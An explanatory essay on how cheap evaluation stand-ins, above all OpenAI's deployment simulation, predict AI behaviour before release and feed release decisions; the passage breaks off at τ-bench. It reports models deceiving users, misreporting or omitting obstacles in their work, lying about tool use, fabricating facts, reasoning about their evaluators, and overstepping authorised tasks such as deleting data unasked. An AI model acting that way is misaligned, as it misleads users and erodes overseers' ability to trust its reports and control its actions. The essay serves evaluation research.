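# Simplified evaluation models of AI behaviour and their use in deployment decisions

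## What a simplified evaluation model is and what a decision needs from it

An organisation must decide whether to release an AI system, or replace one version with another, before it knows how the system will behave with its users. Only real use, or deployment, can settle that, but it is slow and expensive, and a harmful system does harm while the organisation is still collecting data. Developers therefore estimate behaviour by cheaper means, such as putting a few hundred prepared questions to the system, having a second AI play the customer, or calculating an error rate from a formula. A simplified evaluation model is any cheaper stand-in for deployment that is used to estimate how a system will behave there. "Model" has its general scientific sense here, as in a scale model of a bridge, and does not mean the AI itself.

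No stand-in copies real use completely, but it only needs to reproduce the features that affect the decision. How closely it does so is its fidelity. For example, a simulated customer who never makes a spelling mistake is unrealistic. If spelling mistakes affect two rival assistants equally, this flaw doesn't change which one a company should buy, but it may well change whether either is good enough to buy. An evaluator therefore needs to know what decision a stand-in will be used for before judging whether it is good enough.

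### The main kinds

Most evaluations combine several of the following.

- A fixed test set: 500 customer questions with known answers, which every new version of a support assistant has to answer.
- An automated judge, which is a language model that scores another system's outputs: it reads each reply and marks it helpful or unhelpful, in place of a human reader.
- A simulated user: a language model plays an impatient traveller who wants a refund, and keeps up the part for ten turns.
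- A simulated tool: the assistant calls a booking system, and a program returns invented confirmations so that nobody's flight changes.
- A replayed conversation: the new version takes over a recorded exchange at some point and writes the next reply.
- A formula: if each of ten steps in a task fails 2% of the time, 0.98 to the power of ten predicts that the system completes 82% of tasks, provided the failures are independent.

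A single release can draw on several simplified evaluation models. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September 2026 flagship model, include static tests of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to ignore its restrictions), mental-health benchmarks with adversarial simulated users, a test with a broken search tool, and a deployment simulation that starts from internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

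A low score can come from a fault in the simplified evaluation model or in the system itself, and the score alone doesn't show which. When one variant of GPT-5.2 scored below its predecessor on a safety test, OpenAI investigated and found that the grader had caused some of the errors, while the rest appeared to reflect a real regression. Capable systems add a further complication because they may recognise that they are being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not it changes the system's behaviour.

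### Scores, outcomes and regret

Some notation makes the rest easier to state. Let x stand for an option, one of the things to decide between: a system, a version, a setting, or not releasing at all. The simplified model gives each option a proxy score, S(x). In real use the option would have some value Y(x), its deployment outcome. The discrepancy is the difference between them:

D(x) = Y(x) − S(x)

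It is negative when the test flatters the system, and it may differ from option to option. Now suppose an evaluator picks the option with the highest proxy score. The regret of that choice is

regret = Y(best option available) − Y(chosen option)

or how much worse the chosen option is in real use than the best one on offer. Regret is zero whenever the choice is right, however far off the scores were.

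Both quantities contain Y, which nobody knows beforehand. Evaluators learn about Y from paired measurements of the same option or case in the simplified model and in real use. The cleanest source of real-use values is usually a live experiment, or A/B test, which is a randomised comparison of two versions on real users.

Data from real use do not automatically supply Y, though. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) examine the case of automated driving in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. California required companies that tested self-driving cars to report disengagements, moments when the automated system hands over or a person takes over. The companies drove different routes in different conditions, so the counts reflect the difficulty of the surroundings as well as the behaviour of the car, yet readers have treated them as a safety ranking. Raw crash counts are also hard to compare,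 because a firm that drives more miles has more opportunities to crash. Lin and colleagues want any comparison to state what event was counted, over how much exposure, in which domain and against which comparator. Similarly, 40 complaints about version A of an AI assistant and 20 about version B are hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations each version had.

The choice of what Y measures also matters. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 deployment cases in which systems did well on benchmarks but were disappointingly useful in practice. They argue that the outcome to measure is how a system changes what a person can do. In one hypothetical example, a vendor offers a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers and reports an 89% pass rate on programming problems and 32% faster completion of tickets. Those figures would lead to deployment under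 the standard procedure, but nobody has asked whether junior engineers still learn to program, or whether the security team will spend the saved hours on repairs. Mondal and Bhardwaj would keep the results separate for each group of users because they think averaging hides harm. However, they concede that a deployment decision requires ranking the options, and so at some point a weighted sum of the results. A single Y(x) is that sum, so setting its weights is already part of the deployment decision.

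### Four kinds of decision

Suppose a company tests three assistants, A, B and C, and they complete 90%, 85% and 80% of the test tasks. The table shows two ways real use might turn out.

| Assistant | Test score S | Real success Y, even discrepancy | D | Real success Y, uneven discrepancy | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | −20 | 70 | −20 |
| B | 85 | 65 | −20 | 72 | −13 |
| C | 80 | 60 | −20 | 60 | −20 |

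**Meeting a fixed limit.** The company may have a rule that no assistant goes live unless it succeeds at least 75% of the time. For this decision, the level of the score has to be right. With the even discrepancy, all three assistants pass the test but fall short of the limit in reality, and A, the best of them, misses it by 5 points. The correlation between test and reality is 1.0, but correlation doesn't measure whether the scores are at the right level. If releasing and not releasing are equally good at 75%, releasing A has a regret of 5 points compared with not releasing.

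**Choosing among systems.** If the company is going to use one of the three regardless, it only needs to know which is best. The even discrepancy doesn't affect this choice, because A leads both in the test and in real use. With the uneven discrepancy, the company still picks A, but B would have succeeded 72% of the time, so the regret is 2 points. The correlation of 0.78 comes mostly from C, which is last in both the test and real use and which the company wasn't going to choose, so the figure is less reassuring than many people would think.

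A lower correlation can even go with a better decision. Had real success been 70, 60 and 65, the correlation would have dropped to 0.5, and A would have been the right choice with no regret at all. What decides the matter between two options is arithmetic of another sort. B overtakes A when its discrepancy is more favourable by more than A's lead in the test. In the uneven case B's discrepancy is better by 7 points and A's lead is 5, which leaves the 2 points of regret. (Why the option at the top of a long list is especially likely to owe its place to the test is a matter for later.)

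**Approving a change.** The company has one version in service and wants to know whether a new one is better, so it needs the sign of the effect. Suppose B is in service and A is the proposed replacement. The test shows a gain of 5 points, but under the uneven discrepancy users would see a loss of 2. Two versions of the same assistant often share most of their discrepancy, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the sign can be easier to get right than a level. The cancellation fails when the change affects what the stand-in gets wrong. If an automated judge favours long answers, a change that makes answers longer will look like an improvement whether or not users like it. Some companies make these decisions with a ship/test/reject rule, which uses the evaluation result to release a change, send it to a live experiment, or drop it.

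**Setting a parameter.** Many options differ only in a number, such as the share h of requests (in per cent) that an assistant passes on to human staff. The company then needs the location of the optimum. Suppose that the test gives S(h) = 90 − 0.05(h − 20)², with its peak at 20%. Suppose also that the test is too kind to the assistant and about right for the staff, so that the discrepancy shrinks as the staff take on more: near that peak, D(h) = −30 + 0.5h. Adding the two gives

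Y(h) = 60 + 0.5h − 0.05(h − 20)²

The slope of this curve is 0.5 − 0.1(h − 20), which is zero at h = 25. The company sets h at 20% and gets a real success rate of 70%; at 25% it would have had 71.25%. Relying on a test that is wrong by 20 points about the level has therefore lowered the real success rate by 1.25 points. This loss comes entirely from the discrepancy changing by half a point with each percentage point of h, since a constant discrepancy of any size would have left the peak where it was.

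### Sampling error and systematic error

Evaluators usually report an interval around a score, but the interval covers only some of the possible errors in the score. Adding test runs reduces sampling error, which comes from using a finite number of runs, but does not remove systematic error, which comes from the simplified model itself.

Running more test tasks gives a more precise estimate of Assistant A's success rate on the test, but the company needs to know its real success rate, which is 70%. With a score of 90% on 400 independent test tasks, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 87% to 93%. With the same score on 40,000 tasks, the interval runs from 89.7% to 90.3%.

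The same thing happens to comparisons. On 400 tasks each, A's lead of 5 points over B has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 9.6. The interval excludes zero, so A would conventionally be considered the better assistant. On 40,000 tasks each, the interval narrows to between 4.5 and 5.5. But if the discrepancy is uneven, the true difference is −2, which means B is better and the larger test only makes the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

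Automated judges introduce an error that is easy to overlook and that adding test items does not reduce. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) splits a benchmark score into an overall mean plus separate contributions from the system, the test item, the judge, the individual run, and combinations of these. One of these combinations is a particular judge's bias towards a particular system across all items. Because this bias is present on every item, only adding more judges averages it out.

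Suppose, for illustration, that the leaning has a standard deviation of 3 points and that there is no other source of error, as if the test had infinitely many items. The paper's formula for the smallest difference between two systems that an evaluator can detect is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). With one judge, this is 1.96 × √18, or 8.3 points, so A's lead of 5 would be too small to detect. Averaging four judges divides the variance by four and lowers the threshold to 4.2 points. This works only to the extent that the judges' leanings are independent, because averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for long answers.

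*Ask Which, Not How Good* warns that an evaluator who runs each combination of system, item and judge only once cannot separate run-to-run noise from an interaction among the three, and so cannot work out how noisy the measurement is. The paper's design uses three runs.

### The items on the test and the tasks beyond it

An interval also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one percentage. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items like them.

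Suppose an assistant always answers the same 90 questions on a 100-question test correctly and always fails the other 10. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, with no uncertainty, because another run would give the same result. But the questions are a sample from a larger population, and another hundred could have included more or fewer hard ones. The 95% interval for generalized accuracy, the assistant's accuracy across that population, is about 84% to 96%. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes that two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company whose users will send new questions needs the generalized figure and its wider interval.

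The usual calculation averages the scores over all questions and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error. According to NIST, this is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it counts variation in question difficulty as uncertainty even when the questions are fixed. Keller and colleagues compare it with generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that can estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty. They tested the mixed models on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The mixed models give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check.

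The regression also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which can matter to a buyer because an average score doesn't show the difference. NIST gives the example of two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One has word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent between attempts, and their results varied more from question to question. A user who gets a wrong answer about a table will therefore probably get a wrong answer again on a second attempt, while a second attempt at judging an argument is more likely to give a different result.

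Generalized accuracy measures performance on tasks like those on the test, but no regression can establish that users will bring such tasks, so it can still differ from the deployment outcome. For example, OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.2 against prompt injection, an attack that hides hostile instructions in material the system reads, using test sets taken from the same data it had used for training. OpenAI warned that the results do not represent the model's ability to cope with new attacks. In a more serious example from medicine, Mondal and Bhardwaj cite the Epic Sepsis model, a widely deployed system for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in internal validation but later missed 67% of cases.

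### How OpenAI describes its own practice

In *How we measure alignment*, a December 2026 statement, OpenAI assumes that all its measurements of alignment (how far a model behaves as people intend) are indirect. Nobody can put a model into every situation it might meet, the company writes, "so we rely on proxies". It describes three sources of evidence. Fixed evaluations track failures it already knows about, such as a model bypassing an explicit denial or hiding an obstacle from the user. Observation of training and real workloads covers a wider range of tasks. Auditor agents, AI systems given a lot of computing power, alter tasks and environments to search for misbehaviour.

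The three methods estimate different things. An auditor agent that finds a model using another person's credentials shows that the model can do this under some condition, but provides almost no evidence of how often it will. OpenAI therefore validates such findings and builds fixed evaluations from them when it wants to compare models. Observation of real work is limited in other ways. Monitors miss things, rare failures take a long time to appear, safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next, and OpenAI's internal traffic reflects the habits of its researchers. Replayed conversations make models easier to compare because each model continues from the same context.

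One result in the statement shows how a test can get the level of a behaviour wrong and still put models in roughly the right order. OpenAI looked at whether models respect warnings, and paid attention to "metagaming", roughly a model's reasoning about how someone will evaluate it. Models that did a lot of this respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, against the common expectation that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. The test therefore underestimated how often these models respect warnings, but models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in production. This makes the test a poor guide to whether a model meets a fixed limit, but a fairly good one for choosing among models. It could still put the top models in the wrong order, most plausibly when one metagames heavily and another hardly does.

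OpenAI says it bases training and deployment decisions on much more than fixed evaluation scores, including observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing. It understandably gives no rule for combining this evidence, so an outsider who knows every published score still cannot work out what OpenAI will decide.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, for example, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't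 quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user.

The model had also improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. In a Wall Street Journal interview relayed by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), Jain described a trade-off in which a developer has to find the line between a model that stays within its scope and one that stops at the first difficulty. The change therefore made the model better on one measure and worse on others, and no test could settle how to weigh persistence against honesty.

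The public evidence does not show which kind of decision this was. The word "bar" suggests a fixed limit, but the comparison with the predecessor suggests the approval of a change. If the tests exaggerated misbehaviour by the same amount for both versions, the comparison would still hold, but the verdict about the bar might not. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and the original report did not identify them.

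OpenAI has sometimes released a model despite a regression on one measure. Its system card for GPT-5.6 reported a greater tendency than in GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in agentic coding tasks, and OpenAI released the model with safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, nearly two months after holding back that model's predecessor (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted at length in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. Releasing these two models and holding back the other may be consistent, because the released models' regressions may have been smaller or their safeguards better, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this without the scores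 and the limits.

Whether OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a question about regret, and it will probably stay unanswered. OpenAI never released the model to the public, so we can't observe how deployment would have gone, and internal use provides only part of that evidence. Any developer that releases only the systems that pass its tests has the same problem. It eventually learns if a system it released should have failed, but it rarely learns whether one it held back would have been fine.

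## Simulate deployment by replaying past conversations

After releasing a model, a developer can compare the predictions from its tests with how the model behaves in use. OpenAI has built an evaluation method around that comparison, called deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations that users had with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves.

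The main attraction of replaying past conversations is that the count of failures can serve directly as a forecast. Recorded conversations contain each kind of request about as often as users make it, and models seldom recognise them as tests. Ordinary safety tests consist largely of prompts that someone wrote or picked for their difficulty, so a developer can't infer from a 10% failure rate on them how often users will see a failure.

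### How the method works

Suppose OpenAI wants to replace model Y, which is in service, with a new model X.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest. What remains is the opening.
2. Model X writes the next reply to each opening, in an environment as close as possible to the real service.
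3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers add any new kind to their list and fix the graders, which are automated judges with a set prompt for each kind of misbehaviour.
5. The share of replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour.
6. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the two rates.

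The last step pairs the forecast, which is a proxy score, with the rate after release, which is the deployment outcome. However, the same graders produce both numbers. If a grader misses half of a model's lies, it will miss about half in both the simulation and real use, so the forecast can match the rate measured after release even though both are far too low. Agreement between the two is therefore evidence that the replay is realistic, but hardly any evidence that the graders are accurate. Many of the graders also rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers, to tell a lie from a mistake. They would work less well on a model whose written reasoning was harder to follow.

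The simulation leaves out several features of real use. It covers one reply at a time, so the user never reacts to what X wrote, and a long opening still contains Y's earlier replies. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. The conversations come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and they exclude temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Many replies also depend on tools whose state has since changed, so a web search in April returns different pages from the same search in January.

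### Forecasts against real rates

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, but the researchers made those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates.

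In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues compare 60 forecasts with the real rates and report a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. They measure each error by dividing the larger rate by the smaller, so if the real rate is 10, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. The median error was 1.5, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Even the median error matters when a company has a fixed limit. If the company tolerates 20 cases per 100,000 replies and the forecast is 15, an error of up to 1.5 in either direction puts the real rate anywhere between 10 and 22.5, so it could exceed the limit.

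The correlation between the forecast and real rates is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour remain a hundred times as common as others from one model to the next. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 on a logarithmic scale. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast, without any simulation, gives 0.87.

#### Predicting the direction of a change

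A developer deciding whether to approve a change mostly wants to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test for this, a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They could compare the two methods on nine content categories across three model changes, or 27 cases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulation's one error was to predict a fall in sexual content for GPT-5.2, when the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

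The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reported that the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, but that figure covers only the 13 large changes. Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right in 20 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. That leaves 8 correct predictions for the simulation and 9 for the difficult prompts among the 14 smaller changes, which is not much better than chance for either method.

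Extremism also accounts for much of the gap. Three of the 13 large changes concern it, and the difficult prompts missed all three because they produced no extremist replies from any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation gets 9 of 10 right and the difficult prompts get 7 of 10. It is fair to count the three misses, since a test that no model ever fails is uninformative, but the simulation's three successes rest on very few events because extremist replies are so rare (between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000).

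The 12 of 13 is also hard to use in a decision, because before a release a decision-maker sees only the forecast and doesn't know which rates will change a lot. In the published rates, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. That is a useful record for a small sample, and probably a better guide than the 12 of 13 to how far to trust a forecast of a large change.

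#### Against the assumption that nothing changes

Before the GPT-5.4 analysis, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stays where it was under GPT-5.2. The data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A few of the categories show how mixed the results were, in cases per 100,000 replies:

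| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Forecast |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Forecast |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Forecast |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | Old rate |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Old rate |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Old rate |

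The score behind the p-value measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. With K flagged replies out of N and a forecast rate of p, it is

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. The formula punishes a forecast heavily for putting a common behaviour close to zero. Multiplied by 100,000 for legibility, the simulation's score is worse than the old rate's by 100 for fabricated facts and by 57 for calculator hacking, and better by 97 for lying about tools. The sum over all 20 categories is 65 in favour of the old rates, so these three categories account for nearly all of it. A slightly different list of behaviours could have tipped the average the other way, and I wouldn't read the result as proof that the simulation is worthless. It does mean that OpenAI has yet to show that the simulation gives more accurate rates, on average, than last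 month's statistics.

Williams and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so the old rate was hard to improve on as a forecast, and the simulation has a fixed bias that is most noticeable where the rate changed little. The simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This split is informative, but it favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where the rate changed.

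The researchers registered the forecasts in the table on 20 April 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 but a day before they looked at the real data. They had registered an earlier set on 6 March, before the release, and then improved the simulation. The March forecasts were not significantly more accurate than those based on the old rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

After opening the data, the researchers found that they had made two mistakes. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse guide than they were, and a calculation error had done the same to the difficult prompts. With both corrected, the simulation still beats the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers no longer treat this as a confirmed hypothesis because they made the corrections after seeing the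 results.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in the last row of the table, is both the method's best success and its worst failure. It is OpenAI's name for a model using its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action to the user as a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. When the researchers later simulated the GPT-5.1 release, their automated audit found it. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before any user did, but finding one fairly common behaviour is not much evidence of how many others the audit would find.

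For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A team that relied on the forecast would also have got the direction of change wrong, concluding that the problem had shrunk by 85% since GPT-5.2 when it had more than tripled. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

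### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real service, or because the old conversations differ from the ones users will have with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors with another simulation, possible only after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to openings from its own traffic. Because these openings came from the real deployment, any gap between the simulated rate and the real one must come from the environment. The original forecast used the same environment but took its openings from GPT-5.2's traffic, so any difference between the two simulations must come from the openings.

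The two errors multiply:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / own-traffic simulation) × (own-traffic simulation / real rate)

Suppose the real rate of some behaviour is 10, the simulation on the model's own traffic gives 5, and the forecast was 8. The environment halves the rate and the older openings raise it by a factor of 1.6. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is only 20% too low, and a developer who looked only at the forecast would overestimate the simulation's accuracy.

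In the GPT-5.4 data, the simulated environment contributed most to the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with software other than what serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. Calculator hacking fits this explanation because it depends on how the browser tool works.

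This is fairly good news for the method, because engineers can fix an environment but cannot get users' future messages in advance. However, the four models followed one another within months and did broadly similar things, so users had little reason to change their habits. Williams and colleagues say the results are not evidence that the method would remain accurate after a step change in what a model can do. They also found that, for the median category, the misbehaviour rate varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, so part of the apparent forecast error comes from changes in the rate being forecast. Using only the most recent conversations seemed to help, but OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during that time, so the cause is hard to determine.

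Before a release, a developer can run the environment check only on the old model. This is worth doing, but the result applies to the new model only if it is sensitive to the same flaws. A new model that starts using a tool differently will depend on parts of the environment that the old model never used.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

The environment is hardest to reproduce for coding agents, which read files, run programs and send requests over a network, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Rebuilding every outside system as it was at the time is rarely feasible. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would be worse, because the model might delete data or leak secrets while being tested for that behaviour.

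Williams and colleagues therefore use a second language model to invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, and gave the simulator four aids:

- the record of the original run, so that an identical command gets an identical result, including any temporary failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually execute commands that need no outside access;
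- a searchable collection of past commands and the responses to them;
- access to network services that allows reading but no changes.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. With all four aids, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from chance. Each aid they tested helped by itself, and the gains added up.

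A result near 50% shows only that one particular judge could not distinguish simulated runs from real ones. The judge and the simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, and the researchers had spent eight rounds alternately improving each. Even a plausible simulated run could lead a model to misbehave more or less often than it would in reality, so comparing misbehaviour rates is a more relevant check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, OpenAI found its misbehaviour rates to be "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The record of the original run helps least when the new model takes a different path from the old one, and new kinds of misbehaviour are most likely to appear in those runs.

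### Public conversations for outside evaluators

To test whether outsiders could use the method without OpenAI's traffic, the researchers repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting others publish their chats. The researchers drew 100,000 conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write the last reply. The predicted rates differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat predictions of which of two models would do better on a given behaviour were right 64% of the time.

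This is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two similar models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 with real rates. Their errors were much larger in the six categories closest to agentic work, such as lying about tools. One would expect this from the data, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting.

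Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories only modestly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error in forecasts of concealed uncertainty grew about threefold, presumably because a grader needs the chain of thought to judge whether an answer is overconfident.

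Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also appear in an earlier ranking by Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios, and the two rankings order 53 of 55 pairs the same way. But both rankings come from simplified evaluation models, and nobody outside the other companies can compare either one with real use of those companies' systems. Sheahan and Carroll suspect that both may reflect general quality more than the serious failures Petri was designed to find. They also concede that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, though switching to a different OpenAI judge hardly changed the order.

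### Failures too rare to appear

The simulation can find only what happens in the sample. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. If the service handles a billion conversations, users will encounter that failure about 100 times.

Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one, because a single example is unlikely to reveal a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of the real GPT-5.4 traffic would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times among 700,000 conversations. A behaviour is nearly certain to appear ten times only if about 20 appearances are expected, a rate of one in 35,000 conversations. The audit found nothing new, which rules out new misbehaviour only above that rate,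 and only if that assumption is correct.

One remedy is to oversample risky openings and correct for it afterwards. If risky openings make up 1% of traffic but half of the sample, each failure on them counts for one fiftieth (0.01/0.5) in the forecast. The developer gets fifty times as many chances to see such a failure for the same number of replies. This works only if someone can tell in advance which openings are risky. It also can't help with dangers that arise from a new ability, because old conversations don't include requests that users start making only once a model can fulfil them. For severe and rare harms, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests, in which people or other models try to provoke failures.

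### Forecasts for later releases

OpenAI used the method again in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026). It forecast rates of behaviour for GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.4's conversations, but called the forecasting system experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. It also replayed internal coding tasks for the first time in a system card and found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than its predecessor, almost entirely in minor ways.

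Those forecasts have never had a fair test. By the time OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July, it had changed its simulation so much that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the earlier forecasts. OpenAI forecast 56 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 in the April card, and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the new family, in the July card. But when it ran both models through the new simulation, it found no significant difference in harassment between them, so most of the apparent drop must come from changes in the method or the traffic. OpenAI says it will make validation a priority in future cards. It needs to, because only a comparison with real rates after release can show whether a forecast was accurate.

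For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated both the new model and the old one on the same openings, instead of comparing a simulated rate with a real one as it had before, so that errors common to both simulations would cancel. In simulation, the new model produced about the same amount of forbidden content overall, but sexual content rose 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged that this left the risk essentially unchanged.

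Replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, yet one of the changes that OpenAI reports as significant is only a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty. Such a small change is credible only if the simulation distorts both models' results almost equally, so that the errors cancel. OpenAI also used a lenient significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so about one in ten categories with no real change would look significant by chance.

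The forecast for coding agents has been more accurate. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of serious cases of overstepping the user's intent, such as deleting data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. This is encouraging, although some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of the same model, which made the forecast easier. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated runs passed as real in 42% of comparisons, a lower realism score than before, perhaps because a stronger judge notices more.

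OpenAI ran the same kind of simulation before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the simulation covered more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and Astra produced about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI now runs misalignment monitoring on all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, which should give it the real rates needed to check such a forecast beyond its own staff.

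## Check simulated users and fixed tests against results with people

Replaying old conversations can't show how users would respond to the new model, so developers usually test whole conversations with a simulated user. This is cheap and repeatable, but the score depends partly on how the model playing the user behaves. Researchers have begun to run the same tasks with people, which lets them compare the two sets of results, and trials in medicine and biology have made similar comparisons for fixed tests.

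### How a language model plays a customer

Most of the evidence on simulated users comes from τ-bench, a public set of 165 customer service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. It tests agents, meaning language models that can use tools, for example to look up an order or cancel it. A test runs like this:

1. The simulator, which is the model that plays the customer, receives a goal. One task is to exchange a skateboard for a shorter one made of bamboo and, if the shop has several, to choose the most expensive.
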